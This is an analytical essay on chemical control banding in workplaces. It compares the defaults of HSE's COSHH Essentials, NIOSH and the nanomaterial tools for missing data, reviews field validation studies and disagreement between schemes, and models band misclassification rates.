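Nanomaterials have structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across and can behave differently from the same substance in larger grains. Exposure limits mostly come from studies of the larger grains, so there may be few usable data on the nanoscale form of even a well-studied substance. *Application of the Tier 3 NIOSH occupational exposure banding process* (Niang and Barcello, 2024) takes the expert route in this situation for the graphene family, which consists of extremely thin sheets of carbon.

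The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published guidance on control banding for nanomaterials in 2014. Voting on a final draft of the second edition, *Nanotechnologies — Occupational risk management applied to engineered nanomaterials* (2025), closed in December 2025. In the draft, ISO tells users to make "reasonable worst-case assumptions" where there is little or no information, and to choose their precautions accordingly. ISO wants this rule to encourage firms to replace assumptions with data. The main changes it lists since 2014 are to the examples, web links and sources of hazard data.

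ISO also describes several tools, including the CB Nanotool by Paik and colleagues, which draws on what toxicologists know about nanomaterials. Its ranges suit laboratory work with less than a gram of material, and ISO warns they may not suit larger operations.

The French agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety has a control banding tool for nanomaterials. Its 2012 version has five hazard bands and a fixed procedure for missing data. If an authority has classified the nanomaterial, the user adopts that classification. Long fibres that persist in the lungs go straight into band 5, the highest, because asbestos does its damage in that form. For anything else, the user starts with the band of the ordinary, larger-grained material. If there is no ordinary form, the user takes the band of a chemically similar substance and adds one for the extra uncertainty. If there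 is no similar substance, the nanomaterial goes in band 5 until someone learns more.

The user then adds a band if the material does not dissolve completely within an hour, and another if it is more reactive than the ordinary form. If either answer is unknown, the user still adds the band. The designers conceded that they had almost no evidence on how soluble a nanomaterial must be to count as less hazardous. They chose one hour because some insoluble particles can enter lung cells within that time.

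For example, suppose a firm makes a nanoscale version of a powder whose ordinary form is in band 2. The firm adds one band because the particles do not dissolve and another because nobody has measured their reactivity, which puts the material in band 4. If the firm had to start from a similar substance in band 2 instead of the ordinary form, the material would go in band 5, which requires full containment and a specialist's review however little dust the job creates.

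Only unequivocal data or a specialist in nanomaterial toxicology can change the resulting band. A firm that cannot afford the recommended controls can commission a full risk assessment instead.

It is less clear how often such tools give the same answer for the same material. ISO reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development began a review in 2021 that assessed 32 models and tools, using a common case for each. Shekaftik, Sheikhtaheri and Dehghan (2026) conclude that gaps in the data, differences between users and limitations of the methods all make the tools less reliable and consistent. The remedies they discuss include Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, which express an unknown input as a range of probabilities instead of a single default. Someone still has to choose the probabilities, which a small firm could hardly do without help.

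### What each default costs

The schemes differ most for substances that nobody has studied.

| State of knowledge | HSE's web tool | NIOSH process | French nanomaterial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data at all | Group A | No band until an expert assesses it | Band 5 if there is no ordinary or similar material |
| Tests found no harm | Group A | Band A possible in Tier 2 | Low starting band, raised for low solubility or high reactivity |
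| Known harm that no hazard statement covers | Group A | Tier 2 or an expert in Tier 3 | A specialist can change the band |

A low default gives suppliers a reason not to test. Suppose two suppliers sell equally toxic powders, and only one runs tests. That supplier has to print "Toxic if inhaled" on the label, which puts the powder in group C, and a customer who mixes it by the kilogram needs containment. The other powder has no hazard statement, so it stays in group A, and the customer needs only general ventilation if it is granular. In HSE's web tool, testing an untested substance can only raise its band or leave it unchanged. Suppliers have other reasons to test, such as fear of lawsuits, so the effect may be small. A scheme that lists its high-risk cases, as the EU AI Act does, also has a low default for whatever the list leaves out.

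When missing data put a substance in a high band by default, a test can lower the band, which is a reason to run one. But whoever pays for the controls usually can't run the tests. The workshop owner has to buy the enclosure, while the supplier, who could pay for a toxicology study, loses money only if customers switch to another product. The incentive should work much better in a large company that makes its own nanomaterials, because it pays for both the controls and the tests.

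High defaults for missing data also affect harmless substances. Sugar and starch have no hazard statements, so they would go to an expert under a rule that required one whenever those statements were missing. Using only the official database, Jones and Nicas would have had to consult an expert about 15 of their 19 bagged substances. They note that unnecessary equipment wastes resources and can reduce productivity. HSE's designers had also worried that excessive demands would discredit the scheme with employers.

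NIOSH avoids both kinds of error by withholding the band, but this takes expert time. A firm with 20 poorly documented substances might need a hygienist for a week or two to take them through Tier 2, and those that scored below 30 would still need a toxicologist or a Tier 1 band. Meanwhile, workers may already be handling the substances. ISO likewise expects users of its method to have proven skills in chemical risk prevention, so both methods rely on expertise that small firms lack.

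Some of these problems arise only because a blank on a label does not show whether anyone has looked for harm. American law already requires the data sheet for a mixture to give the percentage of ingredients whose acute toxicity is unknown. A banding tool could use this figure to assign a stricter band to a mixture of untested ingredients while leaving starch in band A. However, the requirement covers only acute toxicity, which accounts for 5 of the 125 points in NIOSH's data score.

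## Whether the recommended controls work in real workplaces

Hygienists in several countries have compared COSHH Essentials with air measurements, and their results conflict. In German workplaces, most readings agreed with the tool's predictions. In American plants that cleaned metal parts in solvent vapour, most readings were above the target even though some form of control was in use.

Much of the conflict arises because the German team compared its readings with the tool's forecast for the job, while the American team used the target for the substance's hazard group. Exposure in a workshop with weak ventilation can match the forecast and still be far above the target.

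### German readings and the forecasts

Martin Tischer and colleagues at BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, published the first large test in 2003. Zalk and Nelson report that the team had 958 measurements, 732 for liquids and 226 for solids. Most came from the institute's own field studies over the previous ten years, and the chemical industry supplied some of the rest. More than 95% came from samplers that workers wore, usually for one to four hours during a single task.

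The team kept only jobs for which the old reports showed what kind of control was in use. They plotted the readings over the range the tool predicts and counted how many fell inside it. They ran no statistical tests because they thought the records and measurements were too uncertain for tests to be useful.

Most of the readings were within the predicted range, but Jones and Nicas list the exceptions. When workers used small quantities of varnish, solvent or adhesive with only general ventilation, 5 to 22% of the samples were above that range. When workers handled powders under local exhaust in dye and grinding-wheel production, 5 to 7% were above it.

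The excess solvent exposures occurred in places such as carpentry workshops, where workers spread a little product over a large surface. COSHH Essentials accounts for how much liquid a job uses but not how widely the worker spreads it, and a thin film of adhesive on a tabletop evaporates much faster than the same amount in a pot.

Most of the data were for jobs using litres or kilograms, with very little for millilitres or tonnes. The test is therefore fairly good evidence for medium-sized jobs but weak evidence for the largest jobs and for the small ones, where the forecasts did worst.

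### American readings and the targets

Jones and Nicas took their readings from the NIOSH workplace investigations they had searched for substances. The reports, dated 1981 to 2002, covered 34 plants that degreased metal parts and 22 that filled bags.

A reading counted as an under-control error if it was above the band even though a control was in place. It counted as an over-control error if it was within or below the band with no control in place, but the tool would have required one.

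| Operation | Controls | Samples | Above the band | Within or below the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degreasing | In place | 179 | 139 (78%) | 40 (22%) |
| Degreasing | None | 167 | 65 (39%) | 102 (61%) |
| Bag filling | In place | 159 | 76 (48%) | 83 (52%) |
| Bag filling | None | 36 | 33 (92%) | 3 (8%) |

For degreasing, the under-control error rate was 78% and the over-control error rate was 61%. For bag filling, the rates were 48% and 8%. These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its text has 140 instead of 139, and its abstract has 3 of 26 instead of 3 of 36. The reports for another 167 samples did not show whether a control was in place.

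Degreasing tanks with controls were above the band twice as often as tanks without them, mostly because of the solvents involved. Of the 179 samples with controls, 141 involved solvents that the tool refers to an expert, which have very low targets, compared with only 50 of the 167 samples without controls. Nearly all industrial degreasing tanks have cooling coils that condense the vapour, but Jones and Nicas did not count these as a control, so the label "None" is slightly misleading.

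The over-control errors occurred mostly with the milder solvents. Where the tool recommended engineering control and the plant had none, 98 of 117 samples were still within the band, compared with only 4 of 50 where the tool recommended calling in an expert. A firm using one of the milder solvents could easily have paid for an extractor it did not need.

### Why 78% is not the tool's failure rate

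The 78% covers every degreasing sample with some control, whether or not COSHH Essentials recommends that control. The result changes when the samples are sorted by equipment. Slot exhaust, the most common type, draws vapour away through openings along the rim of the tank.

| Recommended by the tool | In place | Samples above the band |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering control | Slot exhaust | 30 of 38 (79%) |
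| Expert advice | Containment | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Expert advice | Slot exhaust | 105 of 117 (90%) |

Most of the 139 excesses came from the last row, where plants had weaker equipment than COSHH Essentials recommends. The tool predicts such excesses. It forecasts 5 to 50 ppm when litres of a volatile solvent are used under engineering control, while the target for perchloroethylene, a common degreasing solvent in hazard group D, is below 0.5 ppm. A high reading at such a tank reflects the plant's weaker equipment and, if anything, supports the forecast.

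Without that row, 34 of 62 samples (55%) were above the band, which is the figure Jones and Nicas give for degreasing with the recommended controls. But the improvement comes entirely from the 24 containment samples. Where the tool recommended engineering control and the plant had slot exhaust, the excess rate was 79%, as high as the overall rate. Weak equipment therefore explains most of the excesses, but not those in this group.

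Equipment of the right type that works poorly may explain some of the rest. NIOSH's investigators knew that 13 of the degreasing plants had exhaust ventilation, but they recorded an acceptable airflow at only two of them. HSE's forecasts assume that an extractor works as designed, and its owner can't easily see whether it does.

The 17% for containment is more encouraging, but containment has the least supporting evidence, with only 24 samples, all from tanks that clean parts under vacuum. In these cases the tool had recommended consulting an expert rather than containment, so the samples don't show what happens when a small firm follows the tool's advice to enclose a job.

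The bag-filling results are even less informative about the recommended controls. Of the 76 samples above the band, 75 came from plants that had slot exhaust where the tool recommended containment or consulting an expert. Only two samples came from jobs with slot exhaust where the tool recommended engineering control, and one of them was above the band.

The choice of samples probably made the errors look more frequent than they were. NIOSH's investigators did not pick days at random and often tried to catch busy ones. Jones and Nicas also compared the average over each sampling period, however short, with a band that applies to an eight-hour day. One hour at 80 ppm followed by seven hours in clean air averages 10 ppm, well within a band of 5 to 50 ppm, but the one-hour sample would count as exceeding the band. When they used only samples from devices that workers wore, the results hardly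 changed, at 78% for degreasing and 50% for bag filling.

One of their choices had the opposite effect. They compared each ingredient of a mixture with its own band, whereas COSHH Essentials applies the strictest ingredient's band to the whole mixture.

The share of samples with controls that exceed the limit drops to 9% in both operations when the American legal limit is used. For perchloroethylene, that limit was 100 ppm, 200 times the top of its band. Jones and Nicas did not consider the legal limits a good test because all but one of the limits for the degreasing solvents were about 40 years old. The 9% shows that most plants with controls obeyed an old law, but it is little evidence of whether their workers were safe.

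Jones and Nicas recommended testing COSHH Essentials systematically before promoting it outside Britain. They proposed a study in which a small firm's owner and a trained hygienist would separately apply the tool to the same job, and researchers would measure the air before and after the owner made changes. This would show whether owners enter the right facts and whether the control equipment works. In 2008 Zalk and Nelson still called the lack of research on how users understand and apply control banding tools a glaring weakness.

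### How close the targets are to harm

Meeting a target protects workers only if the target is well below the concentrations that do harm. In *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials and the ILO Chemical Control Toolkit*, Jones and Nicas (2006) calculated a "minimal margin" for each hazard band. This is the lowest toxic dose that could place a substance in the band, divided by the highest concentration that the band allows. They took the doses from the animal tests behind the risk phrases and converted them to eight-hour averages.

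For a vapour, the margin is 24,450 × D / (M × C), where D is the animal dose in milligrams per litre of air, M is the vapour's molecular weight, C is the top of the exposure band in ppm, and 24,450 converts between the units at room temperature.

Their worked example uses the molecular weight of isopropanol, about 60. A vapour just mild enough for group A kills half of a group of rats at 20 mg per litre over four hours, which is equivalent to 10 mg per litre over eight. Group A allows workers to breathe 500 ppm, about an eighth of that eight-hour concentration (24,450 × 10 / (60 × 500) ≈ 8).

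Heavier molecules have smaller margins, because each ppm contains more of the substance by weight. The ranges below are for molecular weights from 250 down to 50.

| Hazard band and type of harm | Margin for vapours | Margin for dusts and mists |
|---|---|---|
| A, death after one exposure | about 2 to 10 | 250 |
| B, death after one exposure | about 2 to 10 | 500 |
| C, death after one exposure | about 5 to 25 | 1,250 |
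| C, organ damage from repeated exposure | about 0.4 to 2 | 190 |

A margin below 1 means the band allows more than the dose that injured the animals. Suppose a vapour with a molecular weight of 150 damages rats' organs when they breathe it at 25 mg/m³ for six hours a day over 90 days, which is about 19 mg/m³ averaged over eight hours. The vapour is just mild enough for group C, which allows 5 ppm, or about 31 mg/m³.

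Group D has no minimal margin, because the criteria set no lower limit on how little of a substance does the harm.

These worst cases combine the most toxic substance a band admits with the highest concentration it allows, so most substances will have a wider safety margin. The calculation also leaves out evidence from humans, which can change a substance's classification.

Brooke had calculated similar worst cases when designing the hazard bands, and knew that some fell below 1. Even so, the bands agreed well with official exposure limits when Brooke compared them. Jones and Nicas accept that result but argue that it may only show that the bands reproduce existing practice, because British experts had used similarly small margins when setting limits in the early 1990s. They cite earlier research showing that American limits from 1976 matched the concentrations already present in industry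 more closely than the concentrations that did no harm.

The US Environmental Protection Agency, which protects the general public, would divide the result of such a 90-day animal study by 10,000. Zalk and Nelson think the comparison with public limits needs explanation. Workplace limits commonly accept a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times what environmental rules allow, because workers are exposed for 40 hours a week and recover in between. The public, including children and the sick, may be exposed all the time. This reasonably defends a margin of 50 instead of 10,000, but it doesn't justify a margin below 1.

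Jones and Nicas wanted HSE to show users the target concentrations, which the booklet left out. Without them, an owner who paid for air sampling could not tell whether the measured concentration was low enough. HSE's 2017 technical guide lists the targets, but it is mainly for occupational hygienists.

### Plants that already had experts

*Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals* (Lee, Slaven and colleagues, 2011) used new measurements from a plant in the American Midwest with 265 employees that made paints and car coatings. Once a month for six months, workers wore samplers for a whole shift while they mixed batches of paint or washed out the buckets. There were 24 samples for mixing and 18 for washing, and each was tested for five solvents.

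COSHH Essentials gives all five solvents the same forecast because they all have medium volatility at the plant's temperature. Their boiling points range from 56 °C for acetone to 138 °C for xylenes. The mixers used more than twice as much xylene as acetone, but the typical reading was 35 ppm for acetone and 0.6 ppm for xylenes.

No single forecast fitted all the solvents. The mixing vessels were closed, but workers poured out the finished paint under general ventilation, so it was unclear which control to assume. The forecast for general ventilation is 50 to 500 ppm, and readings for every solvent except acetone were far below that range. The forecast for containment is 0.5 to 5 ppm, which fitted xylenes, toluene and ethylbenzene but was much too low for acetone.

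The tool recommended expert advice for both jobs because of toluene, which made up 0.6% of the mixing solvents by weight. Its label warned of possible harm to an unborn child, which put it in group D. If the plant had used styrene instead, which had the same American advisory limit of 20 ppm but would have been in group B, the tool would have recommended local exhaust.

Lee and colleagues checked this advice with the standard formula for mixtures, which divides each solvent's concentration by its exposure limit and adds up the results. A total above 1 is too high. For mixing, the average total was 0.25 and the estimated chance of a shift exceeding 1 was 0.02%. For washing, the average was 0.56 and the chance was 24%. NIOSH's usual benchmark is 5%. The washers wore respirators, which reduced their chance to under 2%.

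Lee and colleagues judged that the tool had worked reasonably well. Its advice to call in an expert looks excessive for mixing but was sensible for washing, since workers had to reach into the buckets and an extractor would have been impractical. The plant already employed two hygienists, who sampled the air routinely and supplied the respirators. So the study shows that the tool can identify a job that needs an expert, but not what a firm without an expert would have done.

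The same limitation applies to a Japanese test that Lee and colleagues cite. In 2007 Hashimoto and colleagues applied COSHH Essentials to 12 workplaces of a petroleum company where experts had already measured exposure and installed suitable controls. The tool recommended stricter controls than the experts had chosen in seven cases and less strict controls in none. In eight cases it recommended consulting an expert. Twelve workplaces are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and a tool that refers two-thirds of its cases to an expert saves a small firm less than intended.

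Results from Singapore were similar. Researchers compared the International Labour Organization's toolkit with a national method that can use personal air measurements. According to Zalk and Nelson, the comparison covered 27 processes at small and medium-sized firms, including dry cleaners, printers and metalworkers. When the national method used air measurements, the toolkit rated the risk higher in most cases.

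Another team later returned to NIOSH's investigation reports and compared the tool's forecasts with 757 readings from 94 groups of workers with similar jobs. Most of the readings were low concentrations of vapour, and the forecasts for these were far too high. The overestimate grew rapidly with amount and volatility, probably because the forecasts rise in tenfold steps.

Forecasts that are too high err on the safe side but lead to unnecessary equipment. Kayser, Turczynowicz and Gaskin (2025), in *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, similarly report that most tests found HSE's web tool highly conservative. They recommended it to engineers and managers in the drug industry in June 2025, some months after HSE had been due to close the interactive version.

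### Newer models

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, greatly increased the demand for such forecasts. Since 2007, a company that registers a hazardous chemical in quantities of ten tonnes or more a year has had to estimate workers' exposure in every identified use. Most companies rely on simple computer models that are meant to overestimate exposure, so a use that passes can be considered safe. If a use fails, the company moves on to a more detailed model or to air measurements.

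BAuA funded the largest test of these models, the ETEAM project. It covered four models, including the EMKG-Expo-Tool, which belongs to Germany's counterpart of COSHH Essentials, and the Dutch Stoffenmanager, which took its hazard bands from COSHH Essentials. According to BAuA, the project analysed the models' scientific assumptions, compared the models with measurements on a large scale, and studied how people use them.

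*Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments* (Schlueter and Tischer, 2020) reports that the models usually overestimated exposure, but not by enough for some tasks. Variation between users was a bigger problem. When different people used the same model to assess the same written description of a job, their estimates generally differed by several orders of magnitude, and giving them more information about the job did not make them agree more. In a scheme with tenfold bands, a difference of that size spans several bands, which is probably more than the models' tendency to overestimate can offset.

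Both authors work for BAuA, which develops the EMKG-Expo-Tool, but they report that BAuA is recalibrating the tool because of shortcomings, especially for dusty substances.

Studies of individual trades show where such models fail. In a Japanese study of ethylbenzene, ECETOC TRA, the most widely used model, underestimated exposure in 3 of 52 manufacturing tasks and 27 of 85 painting tasks, all of them in shipbuilding. On Dutch construction sites where workers laid resin floors, 12 of 14 readings were above the estimate. COSHH Essentials had also failed in the German carpentry workshops when workers spread a volatile product over a large surface.

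ECETOC objected that many of ETEAM's data sets had few samples and that the project had sometimes given jobs the wrong code. *The ECETOC-Targeted Risk Assessment Tool for Worker Exposure Estimation* announced a review of the published comparisons, limited to workplace scenarios with at least six measurements. ECETOC's objections to particular error rates are fair, but they don't explain why the same sorts of task keep turning up in studies by different teams.

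Old records often lack details that a model needs, such as the size of the room. *Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH*, the first part of a later American study, avoided this problem by using 53 combinations of task and chemical from NIOSH field surveys, in which investigators had recorded the details for the purpose. Schlueter and Tischer report that the EMKG-Expo-Tool was more cautious than ECETOC TRA, although the result holds only for fairly volatile liquids and a few types of task.

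Stoffenmanager has the most data behind it. Cherrie, Fransman and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure Models for REACH and Occupational Safety and Health Regulations*, count almost 7,000 measurements in tests of it. Some of them helped develop the model, but they acknowledge that it tends to overestimate low exposures and underestimate high ones. It is therefore least cautious where workers breathe in the most. Users can compensate by choosing the 90th percentile, the concentration that the model predicts nine out of ten exposures will stay below, and tests suggest that this is usually cautious enough.

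### Measure first, or advise first

Hans Kromhout, a Dutch exposure scientist, attacked the whole approach in 2002, before any of these tests. Zalk and Nelson recount his exchange with Topping, of HSE, which is the best-known dispute about control banding. Kromhout argued that generic tools ignore how much exposure varies between places, workers and groups, and he put the variation for an eight-hour shift at anywhere from threefold to 4,000-fold. He wrote that choosing controls without measuring exposure would save money at first but was "penny wise but pound foolish".

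Topping replied that Kromhout was ignoring how many firms handle chemicals and how little many of them know. He said the monitoring Kromhout wanted would have an "astronomical" cost, and there were not enough people to do it. Topping agreed that good measurements were extremely valuable for checking controls, and said HSE had never meant the tool to replace them. He added that the tool erred on the side of caution, that experts from the British Occupational Hygiene Society had reviewed it, and that nobody had complained that its advice was too strict.

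Kromhout answered that HSE should have tested whether its tool gave correct and repeatable results before releasing it, and that expert review was no substitute for such testing. He also suspected that such tools were reducing demand for hygienists, and with it the full-time training of new ones in Britain. He was willing to accept them for initial screening.

Kromhout and Topping were partly answering different questions. Kromhout was right that HSE had released the tool with little testing, and later studies support him on variation. But his alternative was out of reach for most of the firms the tool was meant for. In HSE's survey, hardly any small firms mentioned monitoring as a way to check their air. Topping's point that nobody had complained the advice was too strict is weak, because firms could ignore advice they found excessive. Zalk and Nelson add that Topping had no research showing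 that firms had installed the recommended controls or that the controls worked.

Kayser and colleagues cite research in which hygienists' subjective judgements about exposure were no more accurate than chance and tended to be too low, while checklists and models improved them. This supports using a tool instead of unaided judgement, but not instead of air sampling.

Professional bodies have mostly taken a position close to Kromhout's concession. NIOSH's 2009 review concluded that control banding is no substitute for exposure limits and does not remove the need for monitoring or hygienists. It suggested that larger firms would get the most from control banding by using it to decide which hazards to deal with first. IOHA (2010), the international hygienists' association, supported the method but said that it should complement exposure limits and measurement, and that users must be clearly told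 its limitations.

Topping's argument about capacity is still made too. In 2020 Cherrie and colleagues defended exposure models, arguing that European hygienists cannot take enough measurements for every use that REACH covers, and that 2.5 billion workers worldwide have no access to a health and safety professional. Other scientists had proposed more rigorous models that track how much of a substance enters and leaves the air of a room. Cherrie and colleagues replied that most workplaces don't have the data these models need, such as the rate at which a process releases a substance.

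A model for small firms also has to get them to act, and HSE gathered some evidence on that. In its telephone survey of 500 chemical buyers about the printed version of COSHH Essentials, 80% had used it, only 5% found it difficult, and 95% were willing to recommend it. Three-quarters had taken some action to control exposure.

| Action reported | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Checked that existing controls were working | 67% |
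| Gave workers information or training | 48% |
| Changed the control measure | 36% |
| Changed working procedures | 25% |
| Replaced a chemical | 18% |

The most common action was also the cheapest, but it may have been quite useful, since few of the American degreasing plants had records of acceptable exhaust airflow. About a third of users went further and changed their controls. All these figures come from HSE's telephone interviews with users, and nobody sampled the air in their workshops.

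## How often cases land in the wrong band

Nobody can look up a substance's true band, so researchers compare the assigned band with a substitute, such as toxicity tests, an official exposure limit or a second tool's result. The error rate depends heavily on the substitute. Official European hazard classes disagreed with test data for 23% of substances, while banding tools using identical labels disagreed with each other on up to 77%. Errors include under-classification, which puts a case in too mild a band, and over-classification, which puts it in too strict a band. The under-control errors that Jones and Nicas counted in American plants are a separate problem, because the air can be unsafe even when the band is right.

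### Errors on the label

In 2003 Christina Rudén and Sven Ove Hansson compared the European Union's official classes for acute poisoning by mouth with the results in a large toxicity database. Of the 992 substances they could compare, 15% had too mild a class and 8% had too severe a class.

The database tends to record the lowest lethal dose reported, which probably inflates the 15%. But the EU's own experts had agreed on these classes, and a supplier who classifies a product alone may well do worse. In HSE's scheme, "Harmful if swallowed" leads to group B, "Toxic if swallowed" to group C and "Fatal if swallowed" to group D, so an error of one class can change the control by one level. The error has no effect if the substance has a more severe hazard statement of another kind, because that statement decides the group.

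HSE also uses these statements about swallowing to set a target for airborne exposure, although a substance can be much more dangerous by one route than by another. *Can acute dermal systemic toxicity tests be replaced with oral tests?* compares the classes 335 substances received from oral and skin tests on rats. The classes matched for only 17% of the substances. The comparison did not cover inhalation, so it is only indirect evidence about HSE's rule.

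A substance can also land in too lenient a band because its hazard codes are incomplete. Lentz (2019), in *NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding*, gives the example of abietic acid, a known allergen found in tree resin. The German database that Lentz used listed codes for irritation of the skin, eyes and airways, but none for allergy. Tier 1 of the NIOSH process therefore gives band C, with an exposure target of 0.1 to 1 mg/m³ for dust. A code for strong skin allergy would have led to band D, where the target is ten times lower. Lentz warns that hazard codes may lag behind the scientific literature and recommends going on to Tier 2.

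### Tools that read the same label differently

Each designer decides separately which hazard statements belong in which band. In *On the Strength and Validity of Hazard Banding* (2016), Scheffers, Doornaert and colleagues measured how much this matters by running 229 substances with reliable labels and official exposure limits through four schemes. These were COSHH Essentials, the German EMKG, a second German scheme from the accident insurers' research institute, and an in-house scheme at the chemical company Solvay.

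Depending on which schemes were compared, between 23% and 64% of the substances fell in the same band. Since the labels were the same, the differences came entirely from the tables that turn hazard statements into bands. The insurers' scheme tended to give the highest hazard bands and EMKG the lowest, with the British and Solvay schemes in between. Both the insurers' scheme and EMKG are German, and a firm in Germany could pick either.

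Disagreement alone doesn't show which scheme is wrong. Scheffers and colleagues used exposure limits to rank the schemes, and COSHH Essentials came last in overall strength. Solvay's scheme came first, and the company then adopted it worldwide, so the ranking is not entirely disinterested.

The exposure limits of substances in a single hazard band can span a factor of 100 to 1,000, whereas HSE's target ranges span a factor of ten. If the limits were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold range would contain a third to a half of them. So a substance can be in the correct band under HSE's rules and still have a limit well outside that band's target range.

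### Testing bands against exposure limits

Comparisons with exposure limits can show how often bands are too mild and how often they are too strict, provided the researchers report both. Brooke's comparison for HSE reported both. Judged against those limits, HSE's bands were too mild for 2% of the 111 substances and too strict for 46%, whose limits lay above the whole target range.

NIOSH reports how often its Tier 1 bands were too mild, but not how often they were too strict. Lentz and colleagues compared the bands with the exposure limits of 606 chemicals. The band contained the limit or was stricter for 91% of them and was too mild for the other 9%, about 55 chemicals.

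The pass rule goes back at least to 2014, when McKernan and Seaton set the goal in *The Banding Marches On* that 80% of bands should contain the limit or be "more protective". Because this rule counts any over-classification as a success, however extreme, a tool that put every chemical in band E would score nearly 100%.

Tier 1's pass rate is also higher because it can assign only bands C, D and E. Band C, the least strict of the three, allows at most 10 ppm for vapours and 1 mg/m³ for dusts, so every chemical with a higher limit passes automatically. Toluene, with its British limit of 50 ppm, would pass in any of these bands because the target would be at least five times stricter than the limit. A test that counted errors in both directions would mark all such chemicals as over-classified.

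The 91% may be slightly too high even as a measure of how well the procedure avoids under-classification. McKernan and Seaton write that the results of the comparison had already helped to improve the procedure, so the rules were partly fitted to the chemicals used to test them. The number of chemicals also changed, from the 744 that Lentz reported in May 2019, with a pass rate of 91.5%, to 606 in the final report that July.

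Lentz and colleagues object to the comparison on other grounds. Exposure limits often take into account cost and what equipment can achieve or instruments can detect, whereas NIOSH's bands are based only on health. Where a committee has raised a limit for practical reasons, a stricter band may be the better guide to harm. This is a fair reason not to count every strict band as an error, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the process is "accurate and reproducible", because a test that ignores overly strict bands can only show that the bands are rarely too lenient. Lentz and Edmondson (2022), in *Banding Together*, nevertheless present the 91%, and the 98% for Tier 2, to hygienists as evidence that the bands are consistent with the limits.

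In *Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management*, Shin and Byeon (2021) revised a Korean national tool based on COSHH Essentials and applied it to 1,164 workplaces. They rated each workplace from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 in three ways, each using less information than the last.

| Information used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air measurement and exposure limit | 915 | 115 | 123 | 11 |
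| Exposure limit, amount and physical properties | 49 | 212 | 338 | 565 |
| Hazard statements, amount and physical properties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,164 |

The paper prints 149 for the first figure in the second row, but 49 fits both its percentage and the total. Hazard statements put the substance in the top hazard band at every workplace, while exposure limits did so at only 47 workplaces (4%). A tool that gives the same answer for every workplace doesn't help its user decide where to start.

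The study doesn't establish a general error rate, though. Shin and Byeon chose substances that Korean law regulates especially tightly, so severe hazard statements were to be expected. They also had no information on the equipment in each plant, and some of the 915 low-risk workplaces may have had clean air because they already used the controls that a banding tool would have recommended.

### Different users, same job

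Many errors on the exposure side of the scheme come from the person filling in the form. In the ETEAM project, different users' estimates varied by up to several orders of magnitude. Schlueter and Tischer trace the largest differences to two vague inputs, the category of activity and the dustiness of the material. Mistakes about local exhaust ventilation also had a large effect. Participants found all the models easy to learn, but the models that seemed simplest did not produce more consistent answers.

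HSE's tool also uses dustiness as an input. For solids in groups B to D, confusing medium with high dustiness changes the control only if the firm uses grams of the material, because the scheme puts both in the same predictor band at either kilogram or tonne scale. Confusing low with medium dustiness is worse. For tonnes of a group C solid, it changes the recommendation from engineering control to expert advice, skipping containment.

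Kayser and colleagues cite research suggesting that an expert who relies on experience instead of the form may do no better. Hygienists in such exercises usually sort jobs into four categories relative to the exposure limit, so accuracy no better than chance means being right about a quarter of the time.

Even if a user answers every question correctly, the forecasts may not separate high exposures from low ones. For the solids in the Korean data, the typical reading was only about 40% higher in predictor band 4 than in band 2, although HSE's forecasts for those bands differ by a factor of 100. For liquids, readings in band 4 were about a tenth of those in band 3. Plants that use tonnes of a chemical have probably enclosed their processes, which would explain much of this, but Shin and Byeon could not check whether they had.

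No one has combined such results into a single error rate for exposure. *How to Obtain a Reliable Estimate of Occupational Exposure?*, a review of 45 papers, found that researchers used different measures of reliability and mostly small samples, which makes the studies hard to compare.

### What happens at a band edge

A case near the cut-off between two bands can be assigned a different control because of a difference with almost no physical effect. A group C liquid used by the litre needs local exhaust if it boils at 151 °C, which counts as low volatility. If it boils at 149 °C, it counts as medium volatility and needs containment, so the firm has to pay for an enclosure instead of a hood. According to the formula in HSE's 2017 guide, the vapour pressures of these two liquids at room temperature differ by about 7%, while the tool's forecasts for them differ tenfold.

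The guide also gives two versions of this cut-off. The cut-off is 150 °C at room temperature and, for heated or cooled processes, five times the process temperature plus 50. At the guide's default room temperature of 25 °C, the formula gives 175 °C, so a group C liquid that boils at 160 °C needs local exhaust under the fixed value but containment under the formula. The two versions agree at 20 °C, so HSE probably calculated the fixed values for that temperature.

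The cut-off for short jobs can lead to different controls for nearly identical work. Suppose two workers handle kilogram quantities of a granular group C solid, which normally requires containment. A worker who does this for 16 minutes a day needs containment, but one who does it for 14 minutes needs only local exhaust.

| Daily duration | Control | Highest forecast during the job | Averaged over eight hours |
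|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | Engineering control | 1 mg/m³ | 0.029 mg/m³ |
| 16 minutes | Containment | 0.1 mg/m³ | 0.003 mg/m³ |

The worker with the shorter job breathes in almost nine times as much. Neither average exceeds the target range for group C, 0.01 to 0.1 mg/m³, so the higher exposure doesn't make the shorter job unsafe by HSE's standard. Since each control level changes exposure tenfold, weaker equipment would use up the daily allowance only after 48 minutes, a tenth of an eight-hour day. HSE's 15-minute cut-off leaves a roughly threefold margin, but it also means that jobs lasting between 15 and 48 minutes get a stricter control than the daily average requires.

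The largest jump is in the mask rating. HSE's guide rates masks by the factor by which they should reduce the concentration the wearer breathes. For tonnes of a group D solid, the factor is 40 if the material has medium dustiness and 2,000 if it has high dustiness. The user chooses between medium and high by looking at the powder.

### How many errors to expect

A simple model shows how the share of misplaced cases depends on band width and the quality of the estimates. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which a tenfold band has a width *w* of 1. Suppose the true values are spread evenly across the band, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*.

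Take a case that lies a distance *x* below the upper edge. Its estimate lands in the next band if the error is greater than *x*, and the probability of that is Φ(−*x*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all positions in the band gives the share of cases that cross the upper edge:

(1/*w*) ∫₀^∞ Φ(−*x*/*s*) d*x* = (*s*/*w*) × 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4 *s*/*w*

The same share crosses the lower edge, so about 0.8 *s*/*w* of all cases land in the wrong band.

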